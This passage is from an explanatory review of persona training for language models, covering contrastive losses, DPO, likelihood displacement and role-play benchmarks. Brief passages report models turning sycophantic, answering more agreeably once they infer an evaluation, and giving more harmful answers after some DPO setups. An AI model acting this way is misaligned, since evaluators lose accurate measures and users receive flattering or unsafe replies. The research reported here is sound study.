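Before this training, the model gave contradictions a higher probability (perplexity 12.5) than neutral sentences (36.7). The researchers suggest this is because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. Given a neutral and a contradictory sentence, the model rated the neutral one more likely only 18% of the time. Training raised this to 78% and raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

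One example suggests that the model learned to lower the probability of a sentence when it contradicted what the speaker had said, rather than to avoid certain words altogether. After a speaker had said "I do not like running though", unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker had said the opposite, training lowered the perplexity of the same sentence from 26.2 to 3.1. Training had less effect on a contradiction about a number. For a speaker who had spent 12 years in real estate, the perplexity of a sentence that said "fifteen years" rose only from 3.1 to 17.6.

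The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the model gave neutral sentences the higher probability 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. These tests measured the probability of sentences people had written, so they don't show how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies.

*The CRINGE Loss* (2022) trains a model to favour a plausible alternative to each unwanted token. It does this by contrasting the unwanted token with one to which the model itself assigns a high probability in the same position. The method outperformed earlier ways of training on negative examples in experiments on safety, contradictions and open-ended dialogue.

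### Scoring whole replies against a reference

The token-level methods add up penalties for separate words. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Group-wise Contrastive Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, scored the reply as a unit instead. They first trained a model by maximum likelihood and kept a frozen copy as a reference. The score of a reply is then

D = log [ p_model(reply | context) / p_reference(reply | context) ]

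and the loss for one wanted and one unwanted reply is

loss = − log σ(D wanted) − log(1 − σ(D unwanted))

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When training begins, the two models are identical, both scores are 0 and each term is 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the wanted reply and halves that of the unwanted one, each term falls to 0.41. The reference makes the comparison fairer, because a long reply has a tiny probability under any model and the ratio cancels much of this out. DPO uses the same ingredients, a log-ratio to a frozen reference model inside a sigmoid, but applies the sigmoid to the difference between the two scores.

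A message can have many good replies, so a reply picked at random as a negative might be suitable. Cai and colleagues therefore used a separate matching model to choose the three best-fitting and three worst-fitting replies to each message. They also chose messages for each reply in the same way. Counting the original pair, each training example had seven positives and six negatives, weighted by how well or badly they matched.

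On PersonaChat, they compared the full method with ordinary likelihood training and with versions that used single examples instead of groups. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer:

| Training | Distinct-1 (%) | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.43 | 12.0 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.40 | 12.9 |
| One positive, group of negatives | 0.46 | 13.1 |
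| Group of positives, one negative | 0.72 | 13.2 |
| Groups of both | 0.85 | 13.7 |

The full method doubled Distinct-1 and also raised it for three other model designs and on two other datasets. But with a single pair, replies were slightly less varied than with likelihood training, and most of the improvement appeared only with several positives, or good replies to the same message. Extra positives might also help ordinary SFT, but the comparison doesn't include an SFT model trained on them, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the contrastive loss and how much from the extra positives.

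Three graduate students compared the two models' replies to 100 messages. They preferred the contrastive model's reply in 53% of cases and the ordinary model's in 10%, with the rest tied. They judged how fluent, informative, coherent and engaging the replies were, but nobody measured whether the replies agreed with a profile.

### Negatives that differ in a few words

In the first stage of their framework, Li, Hu and colleagues turned profile sentences into answers to questions. In the second, they built negative replies that fit the conversation and contradict only the profile, because a negative reply about the wrong topic is easy to reject. To find the words that mattered most, they removed each word of a reply in turn and used a classifier to measure how much less strongly the reply then supported the profile. Another language model then replaced the top word, or the top two or three.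 For example, "Australia" became "America" in a reply about where the speaker's parents live.

The loss resembles Cai and colleagues' but has no reference model. It scores a reply by its average log-probability per token, and the researchers add it to the usual likelihood loss. They apply it only to replies that express something in the profile. Since the wanted and unwanted replies share most of their words, the contrastive term's effects on those words largely cancel, and it mostly trains the words that differ. This partly solves the problem of persona sparsity.

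They tested each stage separately on GPT-2 with PersonaChat, using a classifier to judge the replies:

| Training | Expresses profile | Contradicts profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 71.4% | 23.5% |
| With questions about the profile | 78.2% | 25.6% |
| With contrast | 72.3% | 16.5% |
| With both | 80.6% | 18.4% |

The extra questions made the model talk about its persona more, and contrastive learning made it contradict the persona less. The effect of the questions fits Hong and colleagues' results with better SFT data. Contrastive learning also cut contradictions from 24.4% to 15.6% on PersonaChat's reworded profiles. In an older recurrent model, however, the two stages together raised contradictions slightly, from 17.9% to 18.3%, because the first stage added more than the second removed.

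These results are somewhat circular, because the classifier that judged the replies was the same kind of model, trained on the same Dialogue NLI data, as the one that chose which words to change to create negative examples. A model trained on those examples may partly be learning patterns specific to the classifier. Human raters scored each reply from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for agreement. The full method averaged 0.60, compared with 0.51 for ordinary GPT-2, and the raters saw almost no difference in coherence.

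One test profile describes a churchgoing hunter who drives a Ford pickup truck. When an old man says he is slowing down these days, ordinary GPT-2 replies, "I am good, staying at home this weekend." The model with both stages replies that it just got back from a long day of hunting in its Ford car. The second reply reflects far more of the persona, but neither responds much to the old man's remark.

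### Contrast on top of likelihood

Almost all of these methods add a contrastive term to a likelihood term. The exception is Cai and colleagues' loss, which has no separate likelihood term, but their model starts from a likelihood-trained checkpoint, and half of the loss still makes good replies more likely. The experiments therefore compare SFT plus contrast with SFT alone. They provide little evidence about what contrast would do without SFT, and the gradients for unlikelihood are a reason to expect trouble.

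The contrastive models also used information that the ordinary ones lacked. Li, Roller and colleagues' model trained on labelled contradictions, while the baseline trained only on Reddit and ConvAI2. Cai and colleagues used a matching model to select their examples. Some of the benefit may come from this information, which another method could also have used.

The early models were also weak to begin with. The small GPT-2 is about a sixtieth of the size of the LLaMA 7B that Shao and colleagues later trained to play Beethoven. Dialogue models of the period often gave safe replies such as "I don't know". Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) found in *Am I Me or You?* that leading dialogue models sometimes took on the identity of the person they were talking to. Changes to architecture, training and decoding reduced these mistakes by nearly 65% in their best models but did not eliminate them.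 Almost any training that discouraged stock replies could make such models more varied, which is one reason not to expect contrastive learning to increase diversity as much in a modern model.

### What is still in use

InfoNCE is still a standard loss for training encoders, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* shows, but it isn't usually used to train the model that writes the replies. Su and Collier's tests on larger models removed most of the reason for SimCTG's training loss, leaving contrastive search as a decoding method that needs no special training.

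Contrast can also help choose among replies the model has already written. Li and Deng (2021), in *Bilateral Personalized Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Learning*, used it to select replies that suit both speakers' personas. In their example, a user from Beijing invites a robot from Guangzhou to visit her city. A model given only the robot's persona replies that it wants to go to Guangzhou, while their model replies that it wants to go to Beijing.

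Comparing a group of replies is still used in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *SPS* (2026) describes as one of the most widely adopted reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, has a model write several replies to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group. Unlike the replies in Cai and colleagues' groups, these come from the model itself. When the score is simply right or wrong, the objective can be rewritten as a contrast that raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. The weight of this contrast depends on how mixed the results are. It is 0.5 if four of eight replies are right, and zero if all eight are, because there is nothing to compare. Training a persona seldom involves right answers that a program can check, so using GRPO for it usually requires a judge to supply the scores.

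Preference pairs have largely replaced the earlier losses for training on fixed examples of good and bad replies. Unlikelihood training needs someone to identify the unwanted text, Cai and colleagues' method needs a matching model, and Li, Hu and colleagues' needs a system for editing words. DPO needs only two replies and a judgement about which is better. The earlier ways of making bad replies are still useful, since a reply with "Australia" changed to "America" can be the rejected reply in a pair.

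## How does DPO teach a persona, and how can it go wrong?

DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, one chosen and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on preferences. RLHF first trains a reward model to score replies, using people's choices between pairs. The language model then writes replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's first character training worked this way, except that Claude chose between the replies instead of people. DPO needs no reward model, and the language model doesn't generate replies during training.

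### From a reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

The average is over replies that the language model writes. A reward model is reliable only on replies similar to its training data, so the second term keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the same model after SFT. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

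This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of

log [ model(reply) / ( reference(reply) · exp(reward/β) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the model and the denominator, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows step by step. The denominator doesn't add up to one over all replies, but dividing it by its sum, Z, fixes that and changes the average only by a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is

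best(reply) = reference(reply) · exp(reward/β) / Z

The three possible replies to the riding invitation have reference probabilities of 0.2 (in persona), 0.5 (generic) and 0.3 (contradicts the persona). If their rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and β is 1, the products are 0.544, 0.5 and 0.110. Their sum, Z, is 1.154, so the best model gives the replies probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. A smaller β would shift more probability to the in-persona reply. In practice, nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible replies.

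DPO avoids Z by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = β log [ best(reply) / reference(reply) ] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, says that a judge prefers one reply to another with a probability equal to the sigmoid, σ, of the difference in their rewards. In the example, the judge prefers the in-persona reply to the contradiction with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Only the difference counts, and Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels. The log-ratios of the two replies are 0.857 and −1.143, which differ by exactly 2. Putting the model in training where the formula has the best model gives the DPO loss:

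loss = − log σ( β log [ model(chosen) / reference(chosen) ] − β log [ model(rejected) / reference(rejected) ] )

The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin. It starts at zero, which makes the loss 0.69. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β · σ(−margin). The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair the model already separates well has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

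### An InfoNCE loss with two candidates

The sigmoid of a difference, σ(a − b), equals exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), which is a softmax over two candidates. DPO is therefore an InfoNCE loss with one positive and one negative. The score is a log-ratio of probabilities instead of a similarity between representations, and β replaces 1/τ.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They considered a set of replies, one from the best model and the rest from the reference model. Training a model to identify the best model's reply, given a reward for each reply, leads to a loss they call InfoNCA. With two replies and no information except which is better, InfoNCA becomes DPO. In their experiments, using four replies per prompt instead of two slightly improved results on chat benchmarks, although the added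 replies were worse than the best one.

DPO compares the model's probability of giving each reply with the reference model's probability of giving it to the same message, so it doesn't penalize a reply for being common across messages, as contrastive training against random replies does. It penalizes a stock phrase like "I don't know" only if the phrase appears among the rejected replies.

### The three replies again

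As in the SFT example, let each reply be a single choice with its own logit. Raising the log-probability of the in-persona reply pushes the logits of the in-persona, generic and contradictory replies by (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). Raising the log-probability of the contradictory reply would push them by (−0.2, −0.5, 0.7). DPO subtracts the second push from the first, which gives (1, 0, −1), so the generic reply's logit doesn't move.

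The table compares a DPO step that moves two logits by 0.1 each with the earlier SFT step. The last three rows show each method's result once the in-persona reply reaches 0.9.

| | In persona | Generic | Contradicts persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| One SFT step | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| One DPO step, contradiction rejected | 0.223 | 0.504 | 0.274 |
| One DPO step, generic reply rejected | 0.227 | 0.465 | 0.308 |
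| Many SFT steps | 0.900 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| Many DPO steps, contradiction rejected | 0.900 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Many DPO steps, generic reply rejected | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

When the contradiction is the rejected reply, one DPO step lowers its probability more than six times as much as one SFT step does. The generic reply becomes slightly more likely because it gains part of the probability the contradiction loses. After many steps, the contradiction's probability is close to zero. But if the developer rejects the generic reply instead, the contradiction ends up with a probability of 0.090, about twice as high as under SFT. Both cases use the same loss and chosen reply, so the difference in what the model learns comes from the choice of rejected reply.

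*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a language model. One DPO step on a single pair made the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely changed the probability of an unrelated third reply. Replies similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. This spillover doesn't occur in the three-reply example, because its replies share nothing. A persona couldn't spread to new conversations without spillover, but it also lets DPO change the probability of replies that nobody meant to affect.

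### Where the rejected reply comes from

Two real replies differ in many ways, and the model can lower the loss by learning any of them. Length is an easy difference to learn. A reply's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so if training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a reply of 20 tokens gains 0.2 and a reply of 200 tokens gains 2. If the in-character replies are usually longer, the model can reduce the loss just by favouring long answers. SimPO, one of the DPO variants that Lambert describes, uses the average per token instead of the sum.

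The simplest way to hold most things equal is to get both replies from the same model. The developer gives the model a description of the horse lover and uses its reply as the chosen one, then deletes the description and uses the new reply as the rejected one. The two replies will have similar grammar and knowledge, and differ mainly in what the description changed. If the description also makes replies longer or adds stage directions, DPO will train those habits too. The rejected replies will also be mostly generic, and in the three-reply example, rejecting the generic reply made the contradiction more likely.

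The developer can alter the profile to produce a rejected answer that contradicts the persona. The model answers once as the horse lover and once as someone who is afraid of horses. Each answer is in character for its own profile, so stage directions no longer distinguish them. In a dataset with many profiles, like PersonaChat, the same reply can be chosen under one profile and rejected under another, so the model has to use the profile to get both right. With a single fixed persona, the fearful answer is always rejected, so the model may just learn to avoid the word "afraid".

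Another option is to look for contradictions the model has produced itself. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a prompt for an LLM judge that does this. The judge reads a conversation and a new line, then lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one. It would catch a character who mentions a brother and later claims to be an only child. The prompt leaves out the speaker's background, so catching a first statement that contradicts the profile would need a separate check.

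Negatives found this way are realistic because the model makes these mistakes itself, but they can teach it to be vague, since only a reply that says something about the speaker can contradict anything. Suppose the judge flags "No, I'm afraid of horses" and the developer pairs it with "That sounds like a nice day out". A DPO step of the same size as before then lowers the probability of the in-persona reply from 0.200 to 0.195. The chosen reply has to express the persona as well as avoid the contradiction.

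Rejected replies can also come from a weaker model. According to work on "delta learning" that Lambert cites, the gap between the two replies matters more than which models wrote them. One such pairing uses chosen replies from Qwen3 32B and rejected replies from Qwen3 0.6B, and the open model Olmo 3 was trained with this approach. But if both models play the same character, the stronger model's replies will also be better written and better informed, so the trained model may become more capable in general without becoming much more like the character.

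A related problem arises when the chosen reply is a strong teacher's in-character reply and the rejected one is the student's own plain reply, because the two differ in general style as well as persona. The best evidence on such pairs is about safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using different sources of replies to the same 10,000 prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the trained models gave fully harmful answers to 54% of test requests on average, compared with 14% when the model being trained wrote both.

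With GPT-4o's replies, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. A simple linear classifier also separated the chosen replies from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface features of the chosen replies instead of learning to be safe, but they couldn't identify those features. In a similar setup with chosen replies from an existing dataset, the rate of harmful answers was 51%, compared with 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched how relevant the replies were.

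Part of the gap arose because a reward model selected the safer reply when the trained model had written both, but nothing checked that GPT-4o's reply was safer than the one it was paired with. When the reward model selected pairs from the pooled replies of 11 models, including GPT-4o, the average rate of harmful answers was 22%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the reward model's check, and a smaller part came with using only the trained model's own text.

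The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which may be why delta learning can work well for general ability. The warning probably applies to personas too, because a persona, like safety, is more about how a model behaves than what it knows.

Checking the order of pairs would also help with ready-made data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score five open preference datasets. In four of them, its scores contradicted the recorded preference for 20–30% of pairs. Role-playing was one of several task types that each made up only 2–6% of the data in the general-purpose sets.

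### When the chosen reply loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely. Suppose the probability of the chosen reply, "Yes, I love horses", drops from 0.20 to 0.15, and that of the rejected reply, "No, I'm afraid of horses", drops from 0.30 to 0.03. With β at 0.1, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.60, and the probability of the generic reply rises to 0.82. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement.

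It can't happen when every reply has its own logit, as in the earlier table. In a real model, each token has a fixed-length list of numbers, and its logit is the dot product of that list with the model's current internal state. Changing the state therefore changes many logits together.

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three replies lie on a line that measures enthusiasm for horses, with "I don't like horses" at −1, "I like horses" at 1 and "I'm obsessed with horses" at 2. A developer who wants a reserved character chooses "I like horses" and rejects "I'm obsessed with horses". To favour 1 over 2, training has to move the state down the line, which also favours −1. A step of 0.1 lowers the chosen reply's logit by 0.1 and the rejected reply's by 0.2, and raises the logit of "I don't like horses" by 0.1. If the chosen reply started with a probability of 0.60 and "I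 don't like horses" with 0.30, their probabilities are now 0.57 and 0.35.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect in three small open models. They used a dataset of statements about personality and opinions, to which a model answers with one word such as "yes" or "no". After a round of SFT on the preferred word, they ran DPO on a single prompt:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
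|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "maybe", "no", "never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "no", but also "yes" |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts. The first row is harmless because the words that gained probability mean the same as the chosen one. The other two rows are serious for a persona because the model moved towards the opposite opinion. In both, the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

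The same thing happened with full replies. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Similarly, if a persona dataset pairs two sarcastic replies and a judge picks the more sarcastic one, DPO might make the model less sarcastic.

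One way to find the harmful pairs is to add up the model's internal states over each reply, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the chosen sum's dot product with itself. Training on pairs with high scores made the chosen replies less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. Earlier work had blamed the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, but that number didn't predict the effect. So a negative that shares most of its words with the chosen reply, such as one that changes "Australia" to "America", isn't necessarily harmful, but a developer should check it. The older method that made such negatives also had a likelihood term to support the chosen reply, which plain DPO lacks.

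Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO on test data and found that the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected replies had dropped sharply.

### Adding a likelihood term

One repair is to add the SFT loss on the chosen reply to the DPO loss, multiplied by some weight. In the three-reply example, with β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 0.1, the gradients at the start are:

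| | In persona | Generic | Contradicts persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| SFT, weighted | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Total | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logits of both unwanted replies now fall, and the contradiction's falls the most. The SFT weight has to suit β. With a weight of 1, the total gradients would be −0.85, 0.50 and 0.35, which is close to ordinary SFT. Training would again lower the generic reply's logit more than the contradiction's.

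Several losses include a term of this kind, such as DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. ORPO builds the comparison into the SFT loss and, as Lambert notes, needs no reference model. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from dropping. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses worked better. It raised the refusal rate above its starting point, even though Razin and colleagues kept only 5% of the data.

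Chen and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their second method, NCA, classifies each reply separately as coming from the best model or from the reference. This puts each log-ratio in its own sigmoid, much as Cai and colleagues' dialogue loss did in 2020, so a drop in the chosen reply's probability raises the loss even if the rejected reply's probability drops further. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chosen replies became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO.

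### SFT before DPO

Most recipes run SFT before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference or, if there isn't one, making a reference model by SFT on the chosen replies. The pairs then consist of text that the reference model might plausibly write. Running SFT first doesn't prevent displacement, however. In the one-word experiments, the chosen word lost probability both with and without an SFT stage.

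SFT provides a model that already shows some of the wanted behaviour. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) measured how much SFT is needed before DPO. In over 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters, they divided a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference pairs. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

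SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more, the best mix usually used most of the budget for preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters. But DPO without SFT did poorly, most clearly in mathematics. Using under 10% of the budget for SFT improved results on such tests by 15–20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the mathematics answers to find out why. The pre-trained model usually answered in a word or phrase, while the training data contained step-by-step solutions in a set format. DPO alone produced some step-by-step reasoning, but the model learned the exact format only with a little SFT. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty for diverging from the reference model, helped only slightly.

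On stylistic tasks such as instruction following, the benefit of a little SFT was more gradual, and the larger models eventually improved with DPO alone. A persona may still need SFT first if its manner of speaking is far from the model's usual output. A character who answers only in rhyme probably would, because rhyme is as far from that output as worked mathematics is from a one-word answer, but a warmer version of an existing assistant might not.

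*Metis-SPECS* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses preference training instead of SFT for the first stage. It argues that training only on good examples produces a sharply peaked distribution that copies the data and limits generalization.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, also found that DPO worked without SFT. They trained the smallest GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO alone 89.5% and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. They ran each version once, so the differences mean little. DPO's success here is easy to explain, because the task has only two possible answers and making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely. In conversation many replies are possible, so making the rejected reply less likely can raise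 the probability of some other reply instead of the preferred one.

### When DPO did worse than SFT

DPO can make a model worse even after SFT. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from 2023, on the preferred solutions in a dataset of reasoning problems, then continued with DPO or NCA on pairs from the same data. The average score on tests of reasoning, code and mathematics was 56.3 after SFT, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. They suspect displacement caused the drop, since the chosen reply to a mathematics problem is often the correct answer and making it less likely directly hurts performance.

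In the same paper, DPO helped on ordinary chat. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on general preference data scored 7.34 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, compared with 6.45 after SFT alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO suits tasks like role-playing, where the data show which of two replies is better but neither is the only right answer. That is encouraging for personas, but the suggestion is based on general chat, and some parts of a persona do have right answers, such as the name of a character's dog.

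Results also depend on the pairs. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO with the same settings on all five datasets, starting from the same SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B. The average over 14 tests rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with the best dataset, but only to 50.2 with one containing only code. The code pairs raised one programming score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered the score on a commonsense test from 60.4 to 53.4. A dataset that rewards only one trait could similarly weaken other abilities, even if it improves that trait.

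A small chatbot experiment found a similar result, but it is hard to interpret. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) ran DPO on an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Word overlap between the model's answers to 100 questions and the preferred answers fell from 0.304 to 0.228. The training settings may have been at fault, since the loss at one point jumped to almost 34. A good answer can also score low on overlap because it uses different words from the preferred one.

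Lambert now sees DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both open models from 2025, used it after SFT. Most large labs have the resources to use reinforcement learning methods that reach higher peak performance. He also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

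## How are consistency, coherence and diversity measured?

Researchers mostly score trained personas with automatic measures, such as classifiers, word counts and language models that act as judges. They check these measures against human ratings, but human raters also disagree with each other. When three annotators ranked replies for Tang and colleagues, their agreement (kappa) was 0.67, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In *In Dialogues We Learn* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2024), five annotators who compared pairs of replies reached only 0.51 to 0.56.

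### Agreement with a profile

An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. If the profile is "I am a vegetarian", the model should label "I never eat meat" as following from it and "I'll have the steak" as contradicting it. "It's lovely weather today" does neither, and a consistency score depends heavily on how such replies are counted.

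Tang and colleagues use a lenient score, which credits a reply for either of their classifier's top two labels, and a strict score, which credits only the top label. Cheng and colleagues applied both to Llama 2 7B. On the lenient score, a version fine-tuned on conversations without the profiles got 97.4 out of 100, and a version with the profile in its prompt got 98.9. On the strict score, they got 8.6 and 22.3 respectively. A model can therefore get nearly full marks on the lenient score without being given a profile.

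Entailment models check facts, so they miss most of a character's manner of speaking. They also miss contradictions between the character's replies, unless a program compares each reply with all the earlier ones.

A persona classifier can detect manner of speaking. It learns from examples to identify which of several characters wrote a reply, and the persona-trained model's score is how often the classifier names the intended character. But the classifier will use whatever cue is easiest, so a model playing a pirate could get a perfect score by starting every reply with "Arr" while getting everything else about the character wrong.

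### Questionnaires and behaviour

To measure traits such as agreeableness, many researchers give the model a personality questionnaire written for people, such as the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 self-rating items. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) objected to this practice early on, and *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) points out that the answers may not match what a model does in real situations. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites a finding that several families of models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

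*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in twelve instruction-tuned models, using tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion. Changing its answer to match the user's counted as sycophancy. In another, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some carried rewards and others penalties. Studies of people predict that agreeable individuals conform more and that those with more self-control take fewer risks.

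The models' questionnaire answers did little to predict their behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected in people, compared with 50% by chance. Post-training had made the answers more consistent from one run to the next, so a questionnaire can give repeatable results and still fail to predict behaviour.

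Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable. A regression could easily detect this instruction from the models' questionnaire answers (coefficient 3.95) but not from their sycophancy (0.03). The signal from sycophancy was weak and inconsistent across three wordings of the instruction.

Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. The experiment left out reasoning models, and its personas came from prompts, so it doesn't show whether training a persona would change behaviour more. It is still a reason to distrust questionnaires as a test of training. A model trained on replies like "I'm a very patient person" may learn to describe itself as patient without becoming patient. Maiya and colleagues instead use a test of revealed preferences, which lets them infer a model's traits from how it replies.

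### Benchmarks for role-play

*CharacterEval* (2024) is a Chinese benchmark with 1,785 dialogues and 77 characters from novels and scripts. It has thirteen metrics, and a reward model trained on human ratings, CharacterRM, scores the subjective ones. Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning*, define the twelve that they use. Some have narrower meanings than their names suggest:

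- "Consistency" means that a character's replies don't contradict one another during a conversation. Agreement with the profile comes under other metrics, such as knowledge accuracy.
- "Persona behaviour" covers actions and expressions described in brackets, so a model that writes no stage directions may lose points even if it speaks in character.
- "Expression diversity" is a rating of how expressive a reply is. It doesn't show how much the model's answers would vary if someone asked the same question again.

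Most replies reveal little about a character, so *CharacterBench* uses questions designed to bring out a particular quality. A character from 17th-century England, for example, is asked whether he is familiar with computers. If he says yes, he has failed to stay within the limits of his knowledge. The benchmark covers 3,956 characters and eleven qualities, including memory, empathy and morality. It leaves out the Big Five personality traits because testing them requires a very full profile and standardised conditions.

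Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided judges in *SocialBench*. Their questions cover 500 characters and are mostly multiple choice. In style questions, the wrong options express the character's line in a different tone, and in knowledge questions, they change facts such as a time or place. To test memory, the user repeats a question after many turns, and a program counts how many of the expected keywords appear in the answer. Scoring without judges is cheap and repeatable, but recognising a good line is easier than writing one, and a muddled answer can contain all the right keywords.

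Recent papers still use these benchmarks. *CRPO* (2026) uses SocialBench, and *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses CharacterEval, CharacterBench and CoSER. The second paper scores CoSER with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, so CoSER scores from different papers may not be comparable.

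### How well language models judge characters

*CharacterBench* compares automatic judges' scores with human scores. The table gives the correlations for the English version. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. In the middle column, GPT-4 also received the fact or event the question was about, if there was one. CharacterJudge is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's human scores.

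| Quality | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with target | CharacterJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the conversation | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Limits of the character's knowledge | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour and manner of speaking | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Human-likeness | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Average of all qualities | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 was much better at checking what a character remembered than at judging how the character spoke, which is a large part of a persona. CharacterJudge did about as well on characters missing from its training data, but the replies it scored came from the same models as its training data, and the human ratings came from the same scoring process. It might therefore agree less with people on replies from a newly trained model.

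CharacterBench also tested whether benchmarks rank models as people do. Ten annotators each chatted with ten models playing two characters, for at least 20 turns per conversation. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.73 for CharacterBench, 0.38 for SocialBench and 0.21 for CharacterEval. For non-fictional characters, CharacterEval's correlation was −0.34, so models that people preferred tended to rank lower. These figures are uncertain because there were only ten models, and the paper was comparing its own benchmark with rivals. Even so, a small gain on CharacterEval is weak evidence that people would prefer the model.

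*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill, whether a judge can tell who is speaking. The judge read two turns of dialogue from a novel, script or video and chose the second speaker from four or five described candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Reasoning models did best, and fine-tuning on role-play data didn't help. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by discarding items where another model was more than 50% confident in the right answer, which left 28,565 of over 110,000. Judges of role-play also usually know which character they are judging. The result is therefore better evidence of how well mid-2025 models understood characters than of how often they would score a reply wrongly.

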